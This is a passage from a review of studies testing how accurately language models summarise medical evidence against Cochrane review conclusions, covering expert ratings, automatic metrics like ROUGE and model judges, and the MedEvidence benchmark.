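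The certainty error in the table concerned a procedure to open narrowed arteries in the brain. The review had found moderate-certainty evidence that adding it to drug treatment raises the short-term risk of stroke and death. A summary that plays down this evidence makes the procedure look safer than it is, so understatement can be as dangerous as overstatement when the finding is a harm.

The specialists also counted fabricated statements in 28% of the reviewers' own conclusions, more than in the models' summaries. Tang and colleagues warn against taking this figure at face value, because the specialists checked the conclusions only against the abstracts. One conclusion, for example, mentioned how severe the patients' artery disease was, a detail that was in the full review but not in the abstract. Cochrane reviewers base their conclusions on the whole review, so checking against the abstract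 alone will flag some correct statements as fabricated. When the specialists chose the best summary, with more than one choice allowed, they picked the reviewers' conclusion 34% of the time, ChatGPT's summary 26% of the time when it was given the full abstract, and ChatGPT's summary about half the time when it was given the main results.

Only one specialist rated each field, so differences in ratings between fields could reflect the difficulty of the field or the strictness of the rater. The study does show that a model can fail to convey how certain a finding is, even when someone has already assessed that certainty.

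### Conclusions broader than the study

When a model rewrites a finding, it can drop the limits on whom the finding covers as well as change how confident it sounds. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, collected 4,900 summaries of single papers from ten models. They looked for three changes: from a statement about particular participants to one about a whole category of people, from the past tense to the present, and from a description to a recommendation. Two coders applied these criteria, and a third, who did not know the source of each text, checked 100 texts and agreed closely with them (kappa between 0.79 and 0.95).

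Of 100 abstracts from leading medical journals, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of this kind. The table shows how many summaries of the same abstracts contained one, both with a plain request for a summary and with a prompt that told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
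| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B (Meta) | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse in every model tested except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may make them more likely, as telling people not to think of something can bring it to mind, but they did not test this. They also suggest that companies train models on ratings from people who prefer confident answers. Setting the randomness of the output to its lowest level cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%, compared with the setting used for most of the other automated requests.

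The researchers also compared models with human summarisers, using 100 full medical articles that specialists had summarised for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The specialists' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the specialists' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). If 40% of the specialists' summaries contained a broad conclusion, this odds ratio would mean that about 76% of the models' summaries did, which is nearly twice as many rather than five times as many.

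The criteria treat harmless and serious changes alike. One trial found that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a certain kind of extra heartbeat, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that it "does not significantly increase" these heartbeats. Investigators reported only that a procedure for blocked leg arteries was safe and that surgeons could perform it successfully, but DeepSeek called it "a safe and effective treatment option". Both summaries count as broader claims. GRADE's own wording for moderate certainty, "X probably reduces the outcome", would also count, because it is in the present tense and refers to no particular group of participants. Systematic reviewers are supposed to generalise, but they do so after looking at all the trials, and a model that summarises one trial doesn't have that basis.

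The results matter most for systems that summarise each study before combining them, as Shaib and colleagues did with GPT-3. If the individual summaries leave out doses, durations and patient groups, the model cannot recover them when it writes the conclusion.

### Sorting the studies into groups first

Human reviewers sort studies by treatment, population or outcome before they draw conclusions. In *Leveraging Hierarchical Organization for Medical Multi-document Summarization*, Hsu, Mei and Wang (2025) tested whether models write better summaries when the studies are sorted this way. They used 30 topics from a collection of Cochrane reviews that include 25 studies on average, and gave the models a one-sentence claim from each study. The plain version presented the claims as a list, while the hierarchical version grouped them under headings and subheadings. A recursive version summarised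 the claims under each of the lowest headings, then combined those summaries level by level into one.

Four raters with graduate degrees in the life sciences compared pairs of summaries without knowing their source. Mistral-7B, a small open model, won 58% of its comparisons when using the recursive method, up from 36% when using the plain list. Headings did not consistently affect the raters' preferences for the larger models, GPT-4 and Claude 3. Claude 3 won 81% of its comparisons when using the plain list and 58% when using headings.

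The same raters preferred the reviewers' own text (the main results and conclusions from the Cochrane abstract) in only 20% of comparisons. They found it complex and unclear, but rated it more relevant to the topic than any model's summary. Four raters agreed only moderately on which summary they preferred overall (kappa 0.38) and no better than chance on relevance, so the clarity result is more reliable than the relevance result.

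Two other raters then compared each summary with ten randomly chosen study abstracts and scored, on a five-point scale, how accurately it reflected each abstract's key claim. The Cochrane reviewers' text scored 2.30, the lowest of all, while GPT-4 scored 3.09 and plain Mistral-7B, a small model, scored 3.18. These scores may not mean that the models reported the evidence more accurately than Cochrane.

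The scoring method probably explains much of this. The scale rewards summaries that the abstracts support, and a summary that goes through the studies one by one will reflect the claim of almost any abstract the raters pick. Reviewers who give little weight to small or badly run trials, or who conclude that the evidence is too weak, depart from what many of the abstracts claim because they have judged them, and the scale can penalise them for this. Hsu and colleagues did not ask the raters whether the models reached the same conclusions as the reviewers, so the high preference for model summaries is weak evidence about the gap that Shaib and colleagues found.

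### Ratings of later models

Models got better ratings in later studies, especially where experts had already done the synthesis. In the blinded randomised trial *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews* (Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker, 2025), ChatGPT-4o wrote plain-language summaries from the abstracts of 18 new reviews, using a detailed prompt based on Cochrane's guidance. Two members of a Cochrane editorial group, both co-authors of the study, and eleven laypeople rated these summaries alongside the published ones. They judged 64% of ChatGPT-4o's summaries good enough to submit with the review, against 36% of the published ones. The October 2026 study *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* reported similarly high ratings for model summaries of a consensus statement on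 rehabilitation after knee injuries.

The editorial members also checked the summaries against ten requirements from Cochrane's guidance, such as a descriptive title and a clear account of the methods. ChatGPT-4o and the review authors, who wrote the published summaries, both did worst at describing the limitations of the evidence, which are evidently hard to convey in plain language. ChatGPT-4o described them adequately in 64% of cases, compared with 36% for the review authors.

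In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026), ten specialists each wrote a referenced summary of 200 to 300 words on one clinical question about headaches. Three models, Anthropic's Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, answered the same questions through a system that searched PubMed, an index of medical papers, summarised each relevant abstract and combined the summaries. Each specialist then rated all four summaries for each of five questions other than their own, without knowing who or which model had written each one.

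| | Specialist | Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness (out of 10) | 9.14 | 9.12 | 8.16 | 8.56 |
| Completeness | 8.86 | 8.40 | 8.26 | 7.86 |
| Usefulness | 8.14 | 7.34 | 6.60 | 6.12 |

None of the differences between Sonnet and the specialists was statistically significant, though the difference in usefulness came close (p = 0.057). The specialists still preferred the human summary in 26 of 50 comparisons. They also correctly identified it as human in 32 of 50 (64%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four summaries.

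The raters' comments suggest differences that their scores did not capture. Raters deducted one point from ten for each flaw, so a serious misreading of a trial could lower a score no more than a repeated sentence. In their comments, they praised writers who interpreted the literature for a clinician, and took "just listing stuff rather than making recommendations" as a sign that a machine had written the summary. They also complained that some summaries were wrongly presented as systematic reviews. Synthesis was one of the features mentioned only by raters who correctly identified the human summary, but just three of them mentioned it. Lozano and colleagues generated the summaries in early 2025 and note that later models may do better.

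Experts made a similar complaint in *DeepER-Med* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), in which developers tested their own new research system. Eleven biomedical experts supplied 100 questions and rated blinded answers from DeepER-Med, OpenAI's Deep Research, OpenEvidence and Google's AI Mode. They rated 77 of DeepER-Med's answers highly accurate, against 69 for the best competitor. They often described the competitors' answers as superficial summaries, which the developers took to mean that these systems had reworded what they found without integrating it. However, only 24 of the questions were clinical, and over half were about the biology of disease, where there is usually no pooled effect to report.

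None of these later studies repeated the 2023 comparison, in which raters checked a model's synthesis of several trials against a Cochrane conclusion, so their ratings cannot show whether today's models would agree with reviewers more than half the time. The ratings do suggest that the writing has improved and that conveying certainty remains a weak point. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents that search the literature themselves, similarly found that open-weight agents, which run on models anyone can download, tended to word a Cochrane review's conclusions too strongly even after reading the review. Physicians have not yet graded those answers, so this finding relies on other judges.

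### What the raters were in a position to judge

Specialists can judge how much an error matters and how useful a summary is, which a count of errors would not show. Tang and colleagues' raters considered it harmless when a summary gave the wrong number of trials, and reserved their concern for reversed findings and missing information. In Lozano and colleagues' study, a rater who had correctly identified the human summary thought GPT-4o's might be more useful because it gave dose ranges.

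Expert readers can find an error in a summary without being able to tell what caused it. Several of the possible causes of the gap could have produced the same felbamate summary. Shaib and colleagues suspected copying, but did not report whether summaries with more copied sentences disagreed with the reviewers more often.

The raters also could not tell whether the reviewers were right, because ten to fifteen minutes with short summaries of abstracts was not enough to reassess how the investigators had randomised patients or how many had dropped out. Few of the raters were chosen for experience in making systematic reviews. *Appraising the Potential Uses and Harms of LLMs for Medical Systematic Reviews* (2023) recruited 16 people with that experience, eight of whom had worked on more than 100 reviews, but interviewed them about model outputs instead of having them score a sample of summaries.

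Samples are also small because expert assessment takes so long. Lozano and colleagues' raters spent over 120 hours on 200 assessments, which covered only 40 different texts on ten questions. More raters would have made the scores for those texts more precise, but testing whether the results hold for other questions would have required a larger set of questions.

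## How summaries are scored automatically, and how reliable the scores are

Expert ratings take a long time, so researchers who test thousands of summaries, or repeat a test for each new model, usually have a program score each summary against the reference conclusion. Early programs compared the wording of the two texts. Newer tests split the texts into single facts or apply a list of criteria, and a model judge, which is a language model that grades another model's summary, assesses each fact or criterion.

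### Comparing words

ROUGE, a family of scores from 2004, measures word overlap. Its simplest version, ROUGE-1, counts the words that the summary and the reference share. Precision is the proportion of the summary's words that also appear in the reference, and recall is the proportion of the reference's words that appear in the summary. Researchers usually report F1, the harmonic mean of the two:

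F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean of precision and recall stays close to the lower of the two, so padding a summary to raise its recall does not help much if precision falls. ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L measures the length of the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order.

In *M3*, Otmakhova, Verspoor and colleagues (2022) built a collection of reviews on eye diseases that shows what word overlap misses. They took correct conclusions and changed up to five words in each so that it no longer matched the evidence. One original conclusion, with a parenthesis removed, is "Heavy alcohol consumption is associated with an increased risk of early AMD" (age-related macular degeneration). The table gives ROUGE-1 scores against this sentence for three altered versions and for an ordinary paraphrase that is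 not from M3.

| Summary | Meaning | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy alcohol consumption is not associated with an increased risk of early AMD | Finding denied | 0.96 |
| Heavy alcohol consumption may be associated with an increased risk of early AMD | Less certain | 0.88 |
| Heavy alcohol consumption is associated with a reduced risk of early AMD | Finding reversed | 0.83 |
| People who drink heavily are more likely to develop early AMD | Same | 0.17 |

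BERTScore was designed to give credit for paraphrases. A language model turns each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects the word's meaning in its context. BERTScore matches each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities. But a summary that says "reduced" instead of "increased" can still score highly, because the two words appear in similar contexts and have similar embeddings, and because one changed word in twelve has little effect on the average.

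Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) used *MedMeta*, a test built from 81 published meta-analyses, and found that BERTScore changes little when a summary's findings are reversed. They gave models the abstracts of the original studies, then the same abstracts with the findings reversed, and the models repeated the reversed findings. The average BERTScore of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, fell from 0.855 with the correct abstracts to 0.845 with the reversed ones. For OpenAI's o4-mini, it rose from 0.835 to 0.840.

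### What early tests of these scores found

Otmakhova and colleagues found that ROUGE scores can rise as summaries get worse. When they added the names of the treatment and the outcome to a model's input, the model copied both into its text and wrote that "Gingko biloba vision improved" after treatment with ginkgo. The average ROUGE-1 score rose from 23.7 to 38.6 out of 100, but in a sample of 50 summaries, the share with the right treatment, outcome, direction and certainty fell from 14% to zero.

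They also used the altered conclusions to test the summarisation models without scoring any generated text. Given the evidence, a model should assign a higher probability to the correct conclusion than to the altered one. Models from 2022 did so in 63–87% of cases when a word was replaced with its opposite, such as "reduced" for "increased", in 50–74% when a "not" was added or removed, and in 50–65% when only the certainty changed. Guessing would give 50%. The models often favoured the correct direction of an effect, but were not much better than chance at favouring the correct level of certainty.

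A year later, *Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations* (Wang, Otmakhova and colleagues, 2023) compared the scores with human ratings of 597 summaries by six systems, most of them entries in a 2022 competition to write the conclusions of Cochrane reviews. Two annotators with undergraduate biomedical training recorded the direction and strength of the claims in each summary and its reference, and whether the two texts concerned the same population, treatment and outcome.

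For individual summaries, ROUGE's correlation was 0.007 with agreement on direction and −0.035 with agreement on strength. BERTScore's correlations were 0.036 and −0.033. All four are close to 0, so the scores were almost no help in predicting the ratings. Noisy ratings cannot explain the result for direction, because the annotators agreed well on it (kappa 0.78 for the summaries and 0.85 for the references). They might partly explain the result for strength, where kappa for the references was only 0.30.

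The scores also put the systems in the wrong order. The system with the best BERTScore came last when five raters compared pairs of summaries with the reference, and the one with the best ROUGE score came last on direction and strength. The ranking covers only six systems, all weak by today's standards, so the near-zero correlations are the more reliable finding.

Stock phrases may partly explain the failure. The systems were trained on thousands of Cochrane conclusions, and some seven-word phrases appeared in up to 70% of one system's summaries. A phrase such as "there is insufficient evidence to support the use" matches many references word for word, but it is the wrong finding for many others.

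Wang and colleagues also tested scores designed for medicine. One compared the populations, treatments and outcomes named in the two texts, and had a correlation of 0.36 with annotators' ratings of how well these matched. Another, designed to compare the direction of the evidence, barely correlated with annotators' ratings of direction.

### Scoring one fact at a time

Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, score summaries by their content instead. Their benchmark, SciConBench, turns the objective of each Cochrane review into a question and uses the authors' conclusions as the reference. Models then split both texts into atomic facts, statements that each contain one piece of information:

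1. A program divides the text into sentences, and GPT-5.1 breaks each sentence into facts.
2. GPT-5.1 replaces vague references such as "this treatment" with what they refer to.
3. A smaller model adds any missing comparison or condition, so that each fact makes sense alone.
4. The smaller model removes facts that do not help to answer the question.
5. It then removes duplicates within each sentence.

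The sentence "The spray probably makes little difference to influenza, but it may cause nosebleeds" would become two facts, each with its own hedge. Two doctors checked 469 facts and judged about 96% of them faithful to the original sentence and 96% complete. One failure came from a sentence stating that an arthritis drug might raise children's risk of lymphoma, with a hazard ratio of 2.64 (0.93 to 7.51). The extracted fact kept the possible risk but left out the numbers that showed how uncertain it was.

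A model judge then compares each fact from the generated summary with the Cochrane review and gives it one of three labels. A fact is supported if the review states or clearly implies it with the same scope and certainty. It is contradicted if it conflicts with the review or overstates it. Everything else is not supported. Precision combines the labels as follows:

precision = (supported facts / all generated facts) × (1 − contradicted facts / all generated facts)

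For recall, the judge checks how many facts from the authors' conclusions appear in the generated summary:

recall = reference facts covered / all reference facts

F1 is again the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For example, a summary might contain ten facts, of which the review supports four and contradicts one, and cover three of the six reference facts. Its precision is then 4/10 × (1 − 1/10) = 0.36 and its recall is 3/6 = 0.50, so its F1 is 2 × 0.36 × 0.50 / 0.86, or about 0.42.

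"Supported" here means supported by the review, not by the studies the model read, so precision measures a kind of agreement with the reviewers. A true statement that the review doesn't mention counts as unsupported. If the summary in the example added five correct statements about the price of the vaccine or a trial published after the reviewers' search, precision would fall to 4/15 × 14/15 = 0.25 and F1 to 0.33. This matters because models write more than reviewers do. Although the prompt asked for one paragraph, GPT-5.1's answers contained about 47 facts on average, against 10 or 11 in the reviewers' conclusions.

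F1 also gives all facts the same weight. If the one contradicted fact in the example were merely unsupported, F1 would be 0.44, only 0.02 higher. The difference would be the same even if the contradicted fact were the main finding and the summary reported that the vaccine increased cholera cases. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that F1 does not measure how much an error would change a medical decision.

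When Jung and colleagues submitted the reviewers' own conclusions as if a model had written them, the average F1 was 0.95, so the scoring method introduces little error when a summary matches the reference exactly. An independent team of experts writing a conclusion from the same studies would probably choose different details and score lower. Jung and colleagues did not test this because a Cochrane-level synthesis takes so long to produce, so nobody knows how far below 0.95 a good human summary would fall. The best models scored around 0.4 when they could not look up the review, and the fair comparison for that figure is the unknown human score, not 0.95.

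### How closely the judge matches doctors

Doctors took about six minutes to check one fact. GPT-5.1's 268 answers alone contained 12,709 facts, which would have taken one doctor about 1,270 hours. Jung and colleagues instead used GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, to check the facts. They tested it on a sample that two doctors had labelled independently, with a third doctor settling disagreements.

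| Kappa (share of identical labels) | Precision, 129 facts | Recall, 119 facts |
|---|---|---|
| The two doctors with each other | 0.519 (69%) | 0.658 (83%) |
| The judge with a doctor, on average | 0.512 (70%) | 0.695 (85%) |

By this measure the judge is about as good as a doctor. But the doctors disagreed on the precision labels for three facts in ten, even though they had discussed their disagreements after the first 50 facts. The judge matched the final labels on 83% of facts for precision and 90% for recall. These figures are probably slightly too high, because Jung and colleagues chose the judge's model, prompt and settings by their performance on the same sample. With only 129 facts in the sample, the margin of error on a kappa of 0.519 is about ±0.12, and probably more, because the facts came from only 13 summaries.

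Some of the judge's errors would lower the scores of good summaries. One fact stated that antibiotics do not meaningfully shorten symptoms in children with acute infections of the nose and sinuses. The review reported no benefit for the common cold or for persistent purulent rhinitis, and both doctors considered the fact supported, but the judge rejected it because it named the condition and the outcome differently from the review. The doctors could read the full review, while the judge received only its abstract and plain-language summary, so the judge may have marked correct details from the review's tables as unsupported. A model that uses the reviewers' vocabulary will score higher under this judge than one that says the same thing in other words.

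The contradiction labels deserve the most caution, since only 19 of the 129 facts in the sample were contradicted. Jung and colleagues also report how many summaries contain at least one contradicted fact, and small errors by the judge can change this figure a lot. If the judge wrongly marked 2% of facts as contradicted, a summary of 30 facts with no contradictions would still have about a 45% chance of being counted as containing one.

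### One score for the whole summary

A judge can also grade a whole conclusion at once. In MedMeta, three models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and Qwen3 235B) scored each conclusion from 0 to 5 against the published one, and Ha and colleagues averaged the scores. To check the panel's scores, they recruited nine people with backgrounds in pharmacy, biology or biohealth, three of whom rated each conclusion. None of the nine was a physician, and most had about two years' experience.

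The correlation between the panel and the human raters was 0.81 in the best of four settings and 0.65 in the worst. Each setting had only 20 conclusions, so the 95% confidence intervals are about 0.57 to 0.92 for the best and 0.29 to 0.85 for the worst.

A high correlation means that the two sets of scores rise and fall together, but they can still differ. On average, the human raters scored conclusions 0.10 to 0.31 points higher than the panel did, which could be chance. The gaps for single conclusions were much larger. Even in the setting with the closest match, 95% of human scores would be expected to fall between 1.18 points below the panel's score and 1.46 above it, on a five-point scale. Errors of this size partly cancel out when researchers average a model's score over 81 conclusions, but the score of a single conclusion is a poor guide to its quality.

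The check covered only conclusions by Google's Gemma and its medical version, MedGemma. The panel also graded o4-mini, one of its three judges, and models related to the other two. Researchers have found elsewhere that model judges tend to favour their own text, and the check could not show whether this raised the scores of o4-mini or the related models.

Model judges seem to do best with narrow questions. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), a jury of ten models decided whether particular facts were present in summaries of patients' records. Its kappa with the majority vote of seven physicians was 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician, and the jury did much better than any single member. Checking whether a fact is present is easier than deciding whether "reduces" overstates a review's finding. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison of five model judges with clinicians in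 which even the best judge reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. The paper recommends checking a judge separately on each criterion. For SciConBench, this would mean calculating a separate kappa for facts that are wrong only in how certain they sound, which Jung and colleagues do not report.

### Different judges, different rankings

*EvidenceAgentBench* scores each answer against a list of criteria for its question. Answers gain points for the right direction, estimate, certainty and wording, and lose points for faults such as an invented citation. A language model judges one criterion at a time, answering yes or no. A second judge from another model family scored the same answers. The two agreed on 94% of 8,047 decisions about answers written when agents could find the review. They agreed on 90% of 1,772 decisions about a set that combined a sample of those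 answers with all the answers written without access to the review.

Most of the disagreement came from one penalty, for citing an irrelevant source in support of the answer. In the set of 1,772 decisions, the first judge applied it to 1% of the answers, the second to 43% and a third to 5%. The penalty deducts 4 points, at least a third of the maximum score of 10 to 12. The first judge's scores showed no clear difference between agents when all of them could find the review, but the second judge's scores separated three pairs. Without the penalty, neither judge's scores separated any pair.

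The judges probably read the rule differently. Many of the penalised answers had told the reader that the source was only indirect evidence, and the rule leaves unclear whether such a source counts as irrelevant. A high rate of agreement over thousands of easy decisions can therefore hide disagreement over one ambiguous rule that determines the ranking. However, both judges found that agents often get the certainty wording wrong, the first in 26.3% of answers and the second in 27.7%.

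The benchmark's author found other faults by giving the judge deliberately empty answers. In 14 of 30 cases, the judge penalised the empty answer as a refusal, until the author reworded the rule. An ordinary program now checks for invented citations by comparing the citations in an answer with the log of what the agent retrieved, because the judge had missed some and wrongly reported others.

Model judges can agree and still be wrong, since they may make the same mistakes. In one answer, an agent called the evidence high-certainty and reported little or no difference, although the review had found the effect very uncertain. The answer later described the certainty as low to very low, and the judge accepted that statement and passed the answer with a score of 0.75. Nobody has yet measured how often physicians would overrule the judges, although the author has set aside 52 answers for them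 to grade. *AI Consilium* and *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a survey of such judges, both caution against carrying results over from one task to another, so the checks on SciConBench and MedMeta are only limited evidence about judges in other tests.

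## Tests in which the model gets the same studies as the reviewers

Polzak and colleagues built MedEvidence by turning findings from Cochrane reviews into multiple-choice questions, which can be scored without a judge. They gave each model the studies behind the finding and counted how often it picked the reviewers' answer. The model does not have to search for studies, so a wrong answer cannot come from failing to find a trial.

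### How the researchers built MedEvidence

The researchers began with 6,709 Cochrane publications from 2014 to 2024. They kept only reviews that included at most 12 reports and had a PubMed abstract for every report, and used 100 of these. Three annotators with one to five years of graduate education read the main results in each review's abstract and turned single findings into questions, which took about 20 minutes each. One question is whether the risk of cholera after two years is higher, lower or the same for people who get two doses of Dukoral compared with people who get a placebo.

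The finished set has 284 questions from ten medical specialties, with five possible answers.

| Answer | When the annotators used it |
|---|---|
| Higher | The reviewers reported an increase, with or without a hedge such as "may" |
| Lower | The reviewers reported a decrease, with or without a hedge |
| No difference | The reviewers reported no difference, or no significant difference |
| Uncertain effect | The reviewers analysed the data but were too uncertain to draw a conclusion |
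| Insufficient data | The reviewers found no studies, or too little data to analyse |

These answers record the direction of an effect but very little about certainty. A model loses no marks for confusing "reduces" with "may reduce", an error that expert readers often criticised in generated summaries. Scores on MedEvidence are probably higher than they would be if a model also had to match the reviewers' certainty.

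The annotators also checked that the supplied texts were sufficient, requiring studies with usable numbers to carry at least 75% of the weight in the reviewers' analysis. Findings of insufficient data have no weights, so for these the annotators supplied studies that tested the treatment without measuring the outcome, or that measured the outcome against a different comparator.

The check makes the test fairer but the questions less typical. Investigators probably use the little room in an abstract for their main outcomes, so a rule that requires numbers in the text will tend to remove questions about side effects and minor outcomes. The limit of 12 reports removes the large reviews, where weighing the studies is hardest. The researchers had the full text of only 114 of the 329 articles, so for most articles a model could not have judged the risk of bias as the reviewers did.

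### The best model matched the reviewers on 62% of questions

The May 2025 version of the study covered 24 models, and the version published in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, added one more. Each model wrote a rationale and then gave one of the five answers, which counted as correct only if it matched the reviewers' exactly. DeepSeek V3, a large model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was the most accurate, at 62.4% (95% confidence interval 56.4% to 68.5%). OpenAI's GPT-4.1 came second with 60.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The accuracies are all multiples of 0.4%, so they appear to cover 250 questions rather than all 284.

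Every model got the same 53 questions wrong. Only two questions were answered correctly by every model, excluding one that never answered in the required format.

When the researchers withheld the studies and asked only the questions, accuracy fell from 62.4% to 32.4% for DeepSeek V3 and from 56.4% to 42.8% for GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller OpenAI model. GPT-4.1 mini still reached about three quarters of its original score from memory.

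The researchers also gave 20 questions to three clinicians, who saw the same texts as the models and spent about ten minutes on each. The clinicians matched the reviewers 72% of the time on average, and the best of them 75%. Polzak and colleagues conclude that the models lag behind clinicians, which may be true, but with only 20 questions the clinicians' average could easily be off by ten points or more. The result does show that 100% is not a realistic standard for someone working from these texts.

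The models did best when the right answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain effect". They seldom chose "uncertain effect", and the better models often confused it with "no difference". The two are easy to confuse because the confidence interval usually includes 1 in both cases, but "no difference" is justified only if the interval is also narrow enough to rule out an effect that matters. Polzak and colleagues attribute the errors to overconfidence, which other researchers have linked to training on human ratings. The answer key may also contribute, since it counts "no significant difference" as "no difference" however wide the interval was.

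Accuracy also rose steadily with the certainty that the reviewers had assigned to the evidence. This is consistent with the models taking trial results at face value, because the reviewers did much the same when the trials were good.

Agreement between the individual studies and the reviewers made an even larger difference. Polzak and colleagues report that DeepSeek V3 was right on 92% of questions where every study, taken alone, gave the reviewers' answer, and on 41% where none did. They interpret the drop as a sign that models do not evaluate evidence critically.

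This comparison is weaker than it looks because the researchers classified each study's answer by having DeepSeek V3 itself answer the question from that study alone. The measure therefore partly reflects how hard the question is for DeepSeek V3, and when a question has only one study, the two tests are almost identical. Clinicians who repeated the exercise on a sample of questions agreed with the model's classification 74% of the time.

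When given all the studies, DeepSeek V3 reached the reviewers' answer in 41% of the cases where no single study had led it there. This can also be read in the model's favour, since a model that only repeated one study's conclusion would seldom get these cases right. But a model might still reach the answer without weighing the studies, for example by noticing that they conflict and choosing "uncertain effect".

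### Questions that the models missed

One of the 53 questions that every model missed concerns lymphocysts, pockets of fluid that can form after surgeons remove lymph nodes. Some surgeons leave a drain in place to prevent them, and the question is whether patients with a drain get more or fewer lymphocysts in the short term. The reviewers pooled two trials and found no significant difference, so the right answer is "no difference".

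DeepSeek V3 went through the trials one at a time. In the first, complications, including lymphocysts, were more common with a drain (p = 0.01), but ultrasound showed free fluid in the abdomen in 18% of patients with a drain and 36% of those without one. The second found no significant difference in lymphocysts. The model classified the evidence as conflicting and chose "uncertain effect".

Polzak and colleagues take this as a failure to reconcile the trials, and it fits the explanation that models repeat findings instead of combining them. DeepSeek V3 also used free fluid as a proxy for lymphocysts, which made the comparison less clear. But the example does not clearly show a failure to reconcile the trials. The text of the second trial does not give the number of lymphocysts in both groups, so the model could not have calculated a pooled risk ratio from it. Two small trials without a significant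 difference also do not show that drains make no difference. An expert who had never seen the review might also have chosen "uncertain effect".

The failure to combine results is clearer in a question about resuscitation, which closely resembles the two invented stroke trials discussed earlier. Three trials of CPR by untrained bystanders compared continuous chest compressions with compressions paused for rescue breaths. None found a significant difference in survival to hospital discharge. When the reviewers pooled the trials, survival was higher with continuous compressions (risk ratio 1.21, 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.46). The model in this example answered "no difference" because survival was similar in all three studies. This is vote counting, and weighting the trials better would not have helped.

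Every model also missed a question about daily testing for COVID-19. In a trial in schools, contacts of an infected person either isolated for ten days or kept attending as long as they tested negative each day. The question was whether the number of infections confirmed by PCR, a laboratory test, differed between the two policies. The reviewers were uncertain because the confidence interval was wide and included no effect, and because many PCR results for staff were missing. Those results came from only 76% of the schools that used isolation and 83% of those that used testing.

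DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference" and quoted a ratio of 0.96 (0.75 to 1.22). This interval is compatible with a quarter fewer infections under daily testing, or with a fifth more, so the trial did not show that the policies were equally safe. The model failed to account for how weak the evidence was. Missing information probably does not explain this, because the full text was openly available. DeepSeek V3 also used the figure for infections with symptoms, although the question was about all confirmed infections.

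The evidence in this case came from one trial, so there was nothing to combine. No model reached 60% on MedEvidence questions with a single study, so much of the benchmark's difficulty lies in judging a study rather than pooling several.

All the models also missed another single-trial question, about whether methylphenidate, a stimulant, relieves fatigue in people with Parkinson's disease. Fatigue scores fell significantly in the group that took the drug but not in the placebo group, and DeepSeek V3 concluded that the drug reduces fatigue. The reviewers compared the improvements in the two groups and found no difference. Their method is the right one, because one group's change can be significant and the other's non-significant even when the changes are almost the same size. The abstract gave no figures for the placebo group, so the model could not have done the reviewers' calculation, but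 it could have detected that the trial report did not compare the groups.

For some questions, the reviewers' answer is open to doubt. Three trials tested whether closing a small hole between the upper chambers of the heart prevents strokes better than drugs do. None had a significant main result (p = 0.37, 0.34 and 0.08), but the third found significantly fewer repeat strokes when its investigators counted only patients who had followed the protocol. The reviewers answered "no difference", as did 16 of the 24 models. DeepSeek V3 answered "uncertain effect".

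Polzak and colleagues think that DeepSeek V3 overthought the question, since reviewers normally analyse patients in the group they were assigned to, whether or not they followed the protocol. The rule is sound, but "uncertain" is still a defensible answer to three inconclusive trials, one of which came close to showing a benefit. A model that only counted significant results would have been marked correct. MedEvidence accepts one answer per question, from one team of reviewers, and Polzak and colleagues suggest that a later version could use the consensus of several experts.

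### Size, reasoning, medical training and prompts

Accuracy rose substantially as models grew from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), but hardly rose beyond that.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, had no consistent advantage. DeepSeek R1, the reasoning version of DeepSeek V3, scored lower than V3, but a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 trained on R1's output scored 58.0%, against 49.2% for the ordinary version.

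Extra training on medical texts did not help in any comparison and usually hurt, perhaps for reasons that have little to do with medicine. OpenBioLLM 8B, a medical model, never answered in the required format. Another medical model, HuatuoGPT-o1 70B, was right on 60% of the questions for which the researchers had only abstracts, the same as Llama 3.1 70B, a general model of equal size. Where every study came as a full text, HuatuoGPT-o1 was right on 3% and Llama on 38%. The researchers let HuatuoGPT-o1 take in only about an eighth as much text at a time as Llama, so they had to give it long articles in pieces. It failed mostly at handling long inputs and following the format.

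Full texts helped strong models but hurt weak ones. DeepSeek R1 scored 4.8 percentage points higher when it received full texts where available than when it received only abstracts. HuatuoGPT-o1 70B scored 24.8 points higher with only abstracts. Polzak and colleagues conclude that publishers' restrictions on full texts limit the best systems, and R1's results support this, though the gain is modest.

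They also tried a prompt that asked the model to appraise the studies. It told the model to act as the author of a Cochrane review and work in two steps. The model first summarised each article, recording the study's design, size and population, and a grade of evidence taken from a table that ranks types of study. It then answered the question from these summaries. The five weakest models improved, but DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by almost 20 points. Accuracy depended on the certainty of the evidence as much as before.

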